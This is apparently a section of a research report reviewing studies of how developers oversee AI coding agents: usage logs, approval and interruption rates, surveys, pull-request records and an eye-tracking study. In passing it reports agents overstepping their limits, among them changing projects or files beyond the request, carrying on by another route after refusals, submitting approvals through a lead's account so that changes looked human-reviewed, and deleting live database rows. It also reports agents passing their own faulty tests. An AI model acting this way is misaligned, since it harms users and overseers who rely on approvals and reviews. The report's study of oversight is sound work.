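If judging and executing are separate, several patterns should appear in data on people who work with AI. These predictions are original to this report.

1. People should hand over execution without handing over planning to the same degree. If their shares of the two rise and fall together so closely that either predicts the other, one scale from tool to agent would do and the grid would be unnecessary.
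2. Reviewers should catch a larger share of errors in plans than in single commands, because they can compare a plan with what they wanted. Equal rates for errors of similar seriousness would count against this.
3. Approval rates on ordinary work should be a poor guide to how many planted errors a person catches. The model fails in practice if reviewers who approve 93% of proposals nearly all catch about the same share of errors.
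4. Giving reviewers an independently worked answer, such as the 19 cents from the tax rules, should improve error-catching more than giving them an explanation written by the AI that made the proposal. If the explanation helps as much, the independence of the standard matters less than the cockpit suggests.
5. People who have to carry out an AI's advice by hand should accept wrong advice about as often as people who approve the same action with a keypress. If doing the work themselves makes them catch far more errors, then who executes deserves much more weight than the grid gives it, and Karnofsky's original line between reporting and acting is a better guide to safety than the case of the pasted reply implies.

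## Usage records: who decides and who steps in

Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that people make, on average, about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, leaving the rest to Claude. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two each, so a handful of heavy users can't explain the result.

Those averages fit the prediction that people would delegate more of the execution than of the planning, but they don't show that the two vary separately. Suppose a person did 90% of the planning and 40% of the execution in one session, 70% and 20% in the next, and 50% and 0% in a third. The averages would still be 70% and 20%, but anyone who knew one share could work out the other, so a single scale from tool to agent would describe all three sessions. To rule out a single scale, we would need cases where people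 delegate more of the execution but do as much of the planning as before.

### How a model credits decisions

Anthropic used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to credit each decision in a transcript to the person or to Claude. This gave two numbers for each session, the person's share of the planning and the person's share of the execution. No researcher read the transcripts, because Anthropic's privacy software releases only totals that cover many people.

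The shop's coding agent session would be easy to score, with the developer credited for all the planning and the agent for all the execution.

Credit is harder to assign when a person accepts a suggestion. Suppose the developer had typed "fix the tax", Claude had asked whether to tax each item or the whole order and recommended the whole order, and she had answered "whole order". The transcript would show her making a planning decision, even though Claude had raised the question and proposed the answer. Suppose a person is credited with seven of ten planning decisions, but three of those seven were choices from Claude's list. The person's share is 70% if we credit whoever chose and 40% if we credit whoever proposed.

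People probably often choose from options that an agent has offered. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude's most common reason for stopping to consult the person was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). A transcript shows who voiced a decision, but not what the person would have chosen if Claude had recommended something else. Finding that out takes an experiment. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the agent was randomly assigned an option to favour, and the 50 professional analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

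Anthropic compared its classifiers' labels with automatic logs and with a stronger model's labels. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code also showed code changes in the logs. That is good evidence of what kind of work people were doing, but no automatic log records who made a decision. The classifiers' labels also matched the stronger model's on most sessions, though two models' labels can rest on the same mistaken assumption. Anthropic thought that the sessions might be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

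Anthropic was also studying its own product with its own model. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies and analysed the results, while Anthropic ran the data collection. This lets outsiders ask questions that the company might not ask, but they still have to trust its software to read the transcripts correctly.

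### Two reasons for a long run

The June study also counted how many actions Claude took in each turn. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions. Even when people made most of the decisions about how to do the work, Claude carried out several steps at a time, so by the test of who acts, it was the agent in both groups.

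People with more expertise at a task set off longer runs of actions, which is evidence against reading long runs as a sign that people are giving up control. Anthropic had a model rate each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, according to how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could rate as an expert by telling Claude exactly which bookkeeping rules a script had to enforce. A typical novice prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words. The difference appeared within every kind of work.

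An agent can take a dozen actions in a row after a page of careful instructions or after a request as short as "fix the tax", so how long it runs is a poor measure of how much the user delegated.

Expert sessions also had better outcomes. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a model classified the person's aim as achieved and the transcript contained at least one concrete sign of this, such as passing tests or a commit (a saved set of code changes).

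| Outcome | Novices | People with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Giving up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that people need a working knowledge of the problem more than mastery of it. Having a software job mattered less. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

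Part of the gap between novices and experts may come from how expertise and success were measured. Asking Claude to run tests makes a person look more expert, and the passing tests then count as evidence of success. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, but the measures of expertise and success still overlap. It also found that managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupation, and suggested this might be because they are more likely to tell Claude when they get what they wanted.

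Anthropic also could not see what happened after a session ended. A repair could count as a verified success because it passed a faulty test the agent had written, and the missing cent would show up later in the shop's accounts.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The study Anthropic published in February covered late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still required approval by default. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among the most experienced.

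Anthropic interpreted this as a change of method, in which beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since a person has to be paying some attention to interrupt. At these rates, in typical sessions of four turns, beginners interrupt once every five sessions and experienced users about once every three.

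But people who auto-approve can no longer refuse a request, so some of their interruptions take the place of refusals. Suppose a turn leads to five permission requests and the person has a 7% chance of refusing each one, roughly what a 93% approval rate implies. The chance of at least one refusal in that turn is 1 − 0.93<sup>5</sup>, or about 30%. The number five is invented and refusals probably cluster, but the example shows that people who auto-approve could interrupt nearly twice as often and still step in less overall.

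People often interrupt Claude for reasons other than correcting it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people stopped Claude 32% of the time to correct it or supply missing technical context, 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to correct or inform Claude in about 3% of turns.

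How much experience changes people is also uncertain. The auto-approve figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out must have averaged about five a day. People that enthusiastic may have been readier to trust Claude from the start. Among Anthropic's employees, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may intervene less because they have stopped checking or because there is less to correct, and the number of interventions would fall in either case.

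### When the agent asks first

An agent can also return a decision to the person by stopping to ask. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Claude stopped to offer a choice of approaches, gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify vague requests (13%), ask for passwords or other access (12%) and get approval (11%). Anthropic cautioned that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

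Outside researchers found the reverse, with people interrupting the agent more often than it stopped to ask a question. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. As of September 2026 the collection included more than 229,000 prompts, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask in about 3% of turns, while people interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Baumann and colleagues were surprised at how much less often it stopped than Anthropic had reported. Developers who publish their sessions may supervise more closely than most, and the two groups of researchers may have counted questions differently. Until someone applies one definition to both sets of sessions, Claude's readiness to ask is weak support for any argument about safety.

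These developers mostly objected after Claude had finished, so counting only approvals and interruptions would miss most of their objections. After roughly 46% of prompts, they corrected the result, rejected it or reported that it had failed. With interruptions included, they objected in half of all turns.

The rate of objections also bears on whether judging and executing vary separately. Baumann and colleagues divided sessions by who wrote the code that developers eventually committed:

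- In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the lines, which they called vibe coding.
- In 34%, the person and the agent both contributed.
- In 25%, the person wrote everything and used the agent for other work, such as explaining existing code.

People pushed back at about the same rate in all three. Developers who had handed over all the writing objected to the results about as often as those who wrote every line. This is better evidence than Anthropic's two averages for treating judging and executing separately, because it compares people who delegated very different amounts of the execution.

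Although people objected at equal rates, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines committed in vibe coding, compared with 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 where people wrote the code themselves. The projects also differed, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. But if vibe coding produced more faults and people objected no more often, they were probably catching a smaller share of them. Vibe coders also kept 65% of what the agent wrote, compared with 56% in shared work. Baumann and colleagues noted that this could reflect better code or less scrutiny.

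### Oversight per turn and per action

Anthropic also reported figures, separate from its Claude Code data, for its public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls (single actions, such as running a command) on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

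This is compatible with the finding that people interrupt Claude Code more on complex tasks, because one measure counts interventions per action and the other counts them per turn. Suppose a simple turn takes 2 actions and a person steps in once every 20 turns, or once every 40 actions. If a complex turn takes 20 actions and a person steps in once every 10 turns, that is once every 200 actions. On complex turns, the person steps in twice as often per turn but a fifth as often per action. The count per action may matter more for the safety argument, since any single action could delete a database.

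Both percentages are upper limits. A model judged from context whether a human was involved in each tool call, and Anthropic staff who checked its work found that it sometimes detected involvement where there was none. For example, it could treat a customer's message as an instruction when the software was only analysing it. If such mistakes are more common on simple tasks, the real gap is smaller than 20 points. People may also have reviewed some of the work later, where Anthropic could not see it.

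Only 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls in the same sample looked irreversible, but a long job is more likely to include one. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. In practice they are surely concentrated in certain kinds of work, such as emailing customers, where people could require approval without slowing down everything else.

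### Approving commands, rejecting plans

The 93% approval rate comes from Anthropic's engineering account of auto mode, published in March 2026. Anthropic gave no dates, sample size or method, so the figure is hard to interpret beyond its rough size.

In August Anthropic reported a newer approval rate of 97%, again without describing its method, and took it as a sign that many people approve by reflex. As we saw with the approval formula, we can't tell from the rate alone whether they do.

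People rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, 13 times the rate for single requests. This fits the prediction that people review plans better than single commands. It is also encouraging for tool AI, because a plan is the kind of report that Karnofsky imagined a person reading before anything happened.

There is a less flattering explanation. A plan contains many decisions, and a person who dislikes any one of them may reject the whole thing. If a plan consists of *n* independent decisions and the person objects to each with a probability of 3%, the chance of rejection is:

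1 − 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>

This reaches 39% when *n* is about 16, so a plan with 16 decisions would be rejected about as often as Anthropic observed even if people examined each part no more critically than they examine a command. Some rejections may also be requests to revise a plan that has no errors. The rejection rates therefore don't show that people catch a larger share of errors in plans than in commands.

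Approval rates also leave out every action the agent took without asking permission. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission requests. Auto mode became the default for most subscribers in August, so approval rates now cover even less of what the agent does.

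Anthropic also had a model regrade real sessions from May and June that its safety software had flagged for harm, using only accounts that had opted in. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, where a second model screens the actions, the figure was 2.4%.

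The comparison is worrying for anyone who relies on manual approval, but it covers only flagged sessions. If the software flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode the more harmful of the two. People also choose when to use each mode, and they may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

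### Reporting the symptom, leaving the diagnosis

Shares and rates are weak evidence of what people contribute, so Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed what developers wrote to their assistants in *Programming by Chat*. They collected 11,579 chats that 899 developers had saved in public code repositories between September 2024 and March 2026. The developers used Cursor and GitHub Copilot, assistants built into code editors.

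Tang and colleagues read samples of the messages to develop 20 categories of intent, then had GPT-5 mini label all 74,998 messages. As a check, two researchers independently labelled 400 of them. Their agreement was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judged by the researchers' final labels, the model found about 85% of the cases in an average category, and about 23% of the labels it applied were wrong. Small differences between categories therefore mean little, but the check was independent, unlike Anthropic's.

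These are some of the commonest intents. A message could have more than one.

| What the developer does | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refines existing code | 24.8% | Asks to update the screen after a change to the database |
| Describes a symptom | 14.8% | "table doesn't update until I refresh" |
| Pastes an error log | 8.8% | Copies in the text of a crash |
| Redirects code that runs but isn't what they meant | 7.2% | Asks why the assistant ignored a file of preferences |
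| Sets limits on the assistant | 6.1% | "only analyze; do not modify the code" |
| Tells it to go on | 5.5% | "continue" |
| Asks it to check code or results | 4.0% | Asks whether a page displays properly on a phone |

24% of messages reported a failure. Developers rarely said what in the code had caused it. They described what they saw or pasted the output, and left the assistant to work out why. Some wrote only that they were "still stuck".

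A diagnosis often determines the remedy. In the shop, a customer paid a cent too much because the program taxed each item separately. An assistant that blamed the rounding instead could round exact halves to the nearest even number, turning 5.5, 6.5 and 6.5 cents into 6, 6 and 6. The total tax would fall from 20 cents to 18 and the customer would stop complaining, but the shop would still be breaking the tax rule. Whoever makes the diagnosis is therefore close to making a planning decision, even if the person stated the goal.

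Reporting a symptom still takes judgment. To write that a table doesn't update, a developer has to look at the table and know what it should do. The developer is comparing two representations, the table on the screen and their own idea of how it should behave, and the assistant supplied only the first. These developers still noticed when something was wrong but left the assistant to find out why. This arrangement works for faults that people can see, but they usually can't see a half-cent error in tax.

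Tang and colleagues discuss the results in terms of distributed cognition. They warn that if people leave diagnosis, understanding and checking to the same assistant, it may become the only judge of what the code does and whether it is right. Hutchins's cockpit procedures guard against this kind of empty agreement. In the data, people delegate each of these tasks, but it is less clear that the same people delegate all of them. Developers asked the assistant to check something in only 4% of messages. The logs omit clicks that accept or reject code, as well as anything a developer read or tried without mentioning it.

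Developers made planning decisions gradually in these chats. Requests for something new made up only 5.9% of messages, far fewer than requests to change what already existed. Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones and more often supplied background or set limits. After that, developers mostly reacted to what the assistant had produced. A developer who writes "Nope, still gray." is adding a requirement that nobody had stated. Developers may only discover what counts as finished after seeing several unsatisfactory versions.

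Other people settled everything early. Tang and colleagues sorted the 4,864 longer chats into six overlapping types. In one type, about 9% of those chats, developers gave a substantial first instruction and then mostly told the assistant to continue. A classifier might attribute nearly all the planning to these developers because they stated the goal and the limits. The record can't show whether they read the output before telling the assistant to continue.

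The sample leans towards small personal projects, and two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor. Tang and colleagues also excluded command-line agents such as Claude Code, partly because people direct them less closely. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) partly fills that gap. It covers 14,789 sessions from the source Tang and colleagues used, 2,588 of them from the command line, and 5,785 from SWE-chat. But much of the outside research draws on the same two collections of volunteers, so the papers are less independent than readers might assume from their number.

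### The name on a pull request

Pull requests show what happens to the work after a transcript ends. They are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can discuss, merge or turn down. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, collected all 33,228 pull requests merged into vLLM and SGLang up to June 2026. Both are open-source projects that make software for running language models, and their developers adopted AI coding tools early and heavily.

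The table compares each project's first period (February to September 2023 for vLLM, January to May 2024 for SGLang) with January 2025 to June 2026. The last row is calculated here from the first two.

| | vLLM, early | vLLM, recent | SGLang, early | SGLang, recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per month | 38 | 797 | 42 | 743 |
| Contributors per month | 12 | 274 | 14 | 186 |
| Comments per pull request | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.74 | 2.81 |
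| Median lines added | 18 | 19 | 26 | 22 |
| Pull requests per contributor | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

In Li and colleagues' figures for vLLM, the number of contributors grew slightly faster than the number of pull requests, so each person was merging about as many as before. The increase in contributors can therefore explain the growth without any individual speedup. Li and colleagues suggested instead that AI may have generated a substantial share of the pull requests, reasoning that individual developers couldn't have sped up enough to explain such growth. AI tools may have helped newcomers join, but so may the software's popularity. The study had no comparison group, and Li and colleagues didn't claim to show what caused the growth.

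They also concluded that people drove the increase, because accounts marked as bots submitted fewer than 0.2% of the merged pull requests. But this identifies only the account's owner, who may not have written the code. If the shop's developer submitted her agent's repair under her own name, it would count as entirely human, and the project's history would not separate her planning, the agent's execution and any review she did.

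The rise in comments is hard to interpret for a similar reason. People discussed pull requests about four times as much even though the requests didn't get bigger, which might reflect closer review, more reviewers or more confusion. The count includes general discussion but not comments on particular lines or formal approvals, which would be the best evidence that someone had examined the code. Meanwhile, the monthly ratio of pull requests merged to those opened fell from 0.69 to 0.54 in vLLM and from 0.70 to 0.62 in SGLang. Review may be becoming the bottleneck, as Gwern's argument about slow human checks would suggest, though maintainers could also be rejecting more poor proposals.

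Even a formal approval may not come from the person named on it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that required someone other than the author to review each change. Of the 263 merges made after that rule took effect, 71 rested solely on an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account, so an auditor counting approvals would have taken them as reviewed by a person.

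Records can also miss a person who did step in. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) follows Copilot's pull requests from the first attempt to the end and counts a human intervention whenever a developer leaves a comment that tags Copilot. Each objection can then be matched with what the agent did next. But this method doesn't count a developer who corrects a rounding command by hand without telling Copilot, even though that developer may have exercised more judgment than most commenters.

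### Work with nobody in the conversation

The June study's 70% also describes only conversations. Anthropic left out runs started by other programs. It also left out single command-line prompts not followed by a conversation, and use through other companies' editors, partly because it can't see such sessions from beginning to end.

Including these runs wouldn't necessarily make the average more accurate. A company might have Claude repair failing tests every night using rules an engineer wrote in March. On any given night, Claude would appear to make every decision, because the engineer did the planning months earlier and stored it in a file. In Hutchins's terms, the process is spread over time, so a single night is too small a unit of analysis. The engineer may also have left the company, with nobody there to notice that the rules no longer fit.

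Even where people take part, their attention is scarce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive use worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that show what the agents are doing and by monitoring them in groups. Other developers often keep less of a record. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions. Monitoring tools can direct people to the output most worth reading, provided the selection process can detect a planning decision buried in a line of code.

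## Surveys and interviews with developers

A usage record can show that a developer approved a command, but researchers have to ask her what she thought it would do and which decisions she considered her own. In August and September 2026, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt asked developers who should do each of 19 tasks, on a five-point scale from the human alone to the agent alone (*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, 2026).

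The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn and their own contacts. Of the 413 people who answered any questions, they kept 242. They removed those who skipped too many of the tasks, gave the same answer to all of them, or failed an attention check. Of those kept, 171 used coding agents at least monthly.

### Keeping the decision, handing over the work

These are the agent users' answers for eight of the tasks. "Human" and "agent" include people who answered "mainly".

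| Task | Human | Both equally | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a change is ready to release | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Deciding when and why to refactor | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that it works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Splitting work into pieces a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
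| Writing the code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Carrying out mechanical refactoring | 8% | 14% | 78% |

The two rows on refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) are the most useful for separating planning from execution, because they concern the same job. Among agent users, 74% gave the decision to the human and 78% gave the work to the agent, so at least half did both. Anthropic's averages couldn't show that the same people keep the decision and hand over the work.

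A single scale from tool to agent could still explain this if everyone hands over execution first and planning later. Comparing agent users with the 69 respondents who didn't use agents partly tests this. Agent users were 1.2 points nearer the agent's end of the scale on carrying out refactoring and 0.6 points nearer on deciding when to do it. People who would hand over more of the execution therefore also seem willing to hand over more of the planning, but the difference is about half as large. The comparison is rough because the non-users had little experience of the arrangement they were describing.

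By the same arithmetic, the row on reviewing implies that at least a fifth of agent users would keep the final judgment on a release but leave most of the reviewing to the agent. This is less reassuring for anyone who relies on a human check, because these users' judgment would depend largely on what the agent reported about its own or another agent's work.

Ververs and colleagues also compared these answers with the 2025 writings of four prominent early users of coding agents. Those four split up the work and chose what information the agent needed themselves, whereas the 2026 respondents would share both tasks. This suggests a shift, but four bloggers are a small group to compare against. The respondents were also saying who *should* do each task, which may differ from how they actually work.

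### What developers mean by collaboration

The survey then described two ways of working. In one, the developer divides the labour cleanly, is free while the agent works and judges the result. In the other, the two work "hand-in-hand", which takes the developer's continuous attention but leaves a good grasp of the result. Respondents chose between them for two tasks:

- The easy task was a familiar kind of change in code they knew well, where it was clear what they wanted and easy to see when it was right.
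- The hard task involved an unfamiliar part of the system or subtle requirements. Mistakes would not be obvious, and the developer would have to maintain the result.

Among agent users, 34% said they would collaborate on the easy task and 78% on the hard one. That is encouraging, because they would pay more attention where errors are harder to see. But the hard task differed from the easy one in several ways, so we can't tell whether they were responding to the hidden mistakes, the unfamiliar code or the prospect of maintaining it.

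A preference for collaboration does not show how much a person decides. In 154 written answers, people used the word for different arrangements. Some meant that they had the final say, or that the agent made suggestions for them to accept or refuse. One wanted to agree on the problem and the solution, then let the agent build it alone, while another respondent's dream was "0% collab 100% divide". A third often let the agent build a prototype first and asked questions until the code made sense, which can leave most of the planning to the agent even when the developer pays close attention.

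Ververs and colleagues concluded that the notion of AI autonomy is "a dead end". They see agents as tools that follow a prompt, and think what matters is whether the agent understands the prompt and the developer understands the resulting code. Karnofsky uses "tool" in a different sense, since these agents carry out their own choices. Their view also fits a page of instructions better than a prompt like "fix the tax", which several programs could follow faithfully while charging customers different amounts.

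### How much autonomy, and on what terms

*From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 current users of coding agents, who rated how independently their agents actually worked in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). About half gave a 4 or 5 for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), compared with 34% for planning.

Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and differences in how particular people treat particular activities.

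This seems to contradict the table above, where answers varied enormously from task to task. The likely reason is that activities such as testing include both planning (deciding what the tests must establish) and execution (writing them). A developer who keeps the planning and hands over the execution in every activity could give all 11 the same middling score. To find out whether people treat planning and execution differently, researchers therefore need to ask about each separately, as in the refactoring questions.

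Respondents stepped in mostly over what the agent was trying to do:

| Reason for stepping in | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way | 65% |
| Its approach was wrong or too complicated | 54% |
| It changed more than they had asked | 51% |
| It was about to change files it shouldn't touch | 35% |
| It was about to run a risky command | 34% |

People may watch the plan more closely than the commands, which is the most obvious interpretation. Another possibility is that agents misunderstand tasks more often than they attempt something dangerous. People can also easily miss a risky command if they aren't looking for it.

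The survey also asked what would make people willing to give agents more autonomy. Its analysis sorted 175 written answers into four overlapping conditions:

- *Reliable* (66%): the agent gets the work right, checks it and remembers the project.
- *Observable* (35%): it shows what it is doing and why, for example in a log that people can review.
- *Bounded* (34%): people can limit what it may read, change or delete without supervising every action.
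- *Reversible* (19%): people can undo its mistakes or contain the damage.

Reliability depends heavily on the model, but the software harness can provide much of what the other three conditions require, and 59% of the answers mentioned at least one of those three. These developers wanted limits set beforehand and ways to inspect or undo the work afterwards, which would let them give up some approvals in between. That could be a reasonable exchange where people can undo the damage, but the developers mentioned reversibility less than any other condition.

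### What a permission request leaves out

Someone who approves a command usually has a purpose in mind, but the permission may cover much more. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent also changed others, which its permissions allowed.

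Refusals can be just as ambiguous. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests during a debugging session. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. A person who refuses to let an agent read a password file might object to that one command, or to any solution that uses the password. The refusal looks the same in both cases, although the first objection concerns an execution decision and the second a planning decision.

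In the survey, 73% of respondents reported fully understanding their agents' behaviour, although 63% also doubted whether agents always did what they claimed. Almost half of the interviewees said they understood their agents' behaviour only partly or not at all. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Another could not see what sub-agents (helpers that an agent starts to work in parallel) were doing or what instructions they had.

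The 107 people who answered the questions about permissions described what they look at. They could choose more than one answer.

| How they handle a request | Share |
|---|---|
| Read it carefully | 48% |
| Skim it | 34% |
| Check which file it names | 32% |
| Check the command or title | 25% |
| Approve by default | 21% |

Of the developers, 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% at unexpected ones. This is sensible, since nobody has time to study every harmless request, but it offers little protection against an ordinary-looking edit that contains a planning decision, such as the rounding command in the tax code. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything".

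Carefully reviewing an agent's finished code doesn't make up for approving its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 61% of the people who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else. The difference is small enough to be chance. The actions included reading secret files and running destructive commands, whose effects may never appear in the code. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without much thought can be reasonable, so the paper doesn't treat every such approval as a mistake.

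Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make people review actions more closely either. Of the people who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and face more requests. However, people who inspected diffs, which display the lines that changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands.

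### Control before, during and after

Other developers describe themselves as in charge. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed 99 more for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. All 11 who built something new during the sessions controlled its design, either by writing the plan themselves or by revising the agent's. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median developer handed over 1.8 steps per prompt.

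The survey answers showed the same division. Respondents called agents suitable for following a well-defined plan 28 times and unsuitable twice. For high-level planning, they called agents suitable 13 times and unsuitable 23 times. No respondent thought agents could replace human decision-making.

The title overstates the evidence. Huang and colleagues recruited people with an interest in AI tools, and developers probably supervise more carefully when a researcher is watching. Three of the 13 developers, all working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead the implementation and didn't necessarily read its code, though they watched its decisions and tried out the result. Both parts of the study were done in 2025, when agents handled shorter jobs than they do now.

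"Control" covers several activities, which Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, separated after interviewing 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. They identified control in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and later review. They didn't sort these by the decisions involved, but the four forms give a person quite different kinds of influence:

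| Form | Example | Over planning decisions | Over execution decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Listing things the agent may never delete | Settles those that apply to every task, such as project rules | Forbids some of them, whatever the task |
| Joint planning | Revising a draft plan with the agent | Makes or approves most of them | Makes a few, for example by supplying a crucial piece of code |
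| Live monitoring | Watching the agent's log and stopping it | Can notice that it has misread the goal | Can interrupt a command, if the person sees it in time |
| Later review | Reading the changes and running tests | Judges whether the result counts as finished | Can correct the code but can't undo every action |

Joint planning also affects how people review the work. Several of the developers treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan", one said, adding that what happened in between didn't matter. In the shop, the rounding command in the code could have been wrong even if the plan had been perfect.

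Others relied on passing tests. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. The shop's developer did much the same with her three worked orders, and the reliability of that check depends on which orders she chose. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although both could have made the same mistake.

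Live monitoring was rare among these developers, who were interviewed in mid-2025. A year later, 57% of respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, and 69% of respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents. Longer tasks may have given people more to watch, since the developers interviewed in 2025 mostly handed over small jobs that finished quickly. The survey format may also explain part of the difference, because ticking a box for "intervene when needed" is easier than describing to an interviewer how one does it. In Claude Code's usage records, people interrupt in fewer than one turn in ten.

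### What reviewers say and where they look

People sometimes contradict themselves within one questionnaire. In the permission survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files while a camera tracked their gaze, which let them compare what the reviewers said with how they looked at the code. People had written all the code, but labels credited some passages to a fictional AI system. Each passage carried the label for some reviewers and not for others, so any difference had to come from the label, not the code.

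Reviewers looked at labelled code for longer. The label added about 5 seconds to an average of 15 on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a complicated 25-line passage. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length with or without the label. Shorter jumps usually mean closer, line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that the label made reviewers slower but no more thorough.

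Few of the reviewers' own accounts matched this result. Twenty of the 32 said the label hadn't changed their approach, though even they tended to glance at the labelled passages, apparently without meaning to. Many of the others said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. They may have been right, because reading the same lines twice takes longer without making the eye's jumps shorter, and most people would call that thorough. An earlier eye-tracking study also found that reviewers who looked longer at faulty code found more of the bugs. The experiment therefore shows that people describe their own reviewing inaccurately, but it doesn't show that the extra time was wasted.

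Developers who intend to review code carefully can also fail because they don't know enough to judge it, even when they pay full attention. Most agent users in the role-splitting survey said they would work closely with the agent on unfamiliar code. But when Dhanorkar and colleagues asked a developer about using an unfamiliar library, the developer said, "I usually will have to trust the model". Another had released a feature in a programming language they had learned within the past month, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

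### What a sense of control can't measure

Self-reports are good evidence of how people want to divide work between themselves and AI, and of what would change their minds. They also help to predict which settings people will choose, since a developer who feels in control is more likely to turn off approvals. In the role-splitting survey, 36% of agent users agreed that for many tasks they trusted their AI tools more than themselves, and heavier users trusted the tools more.

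Developers can't reliably report what share of an agent's errors they catch, because they can't remember errors they never noticed. Suppose two developers each recall catching nine mistakes last month. The first developer's agent made 10 mistakes and the second's made 45, so they caught 90% and 20% of them. Both could honestly describe themselves as careful, and rewording the question wouldn't reveal the difference.

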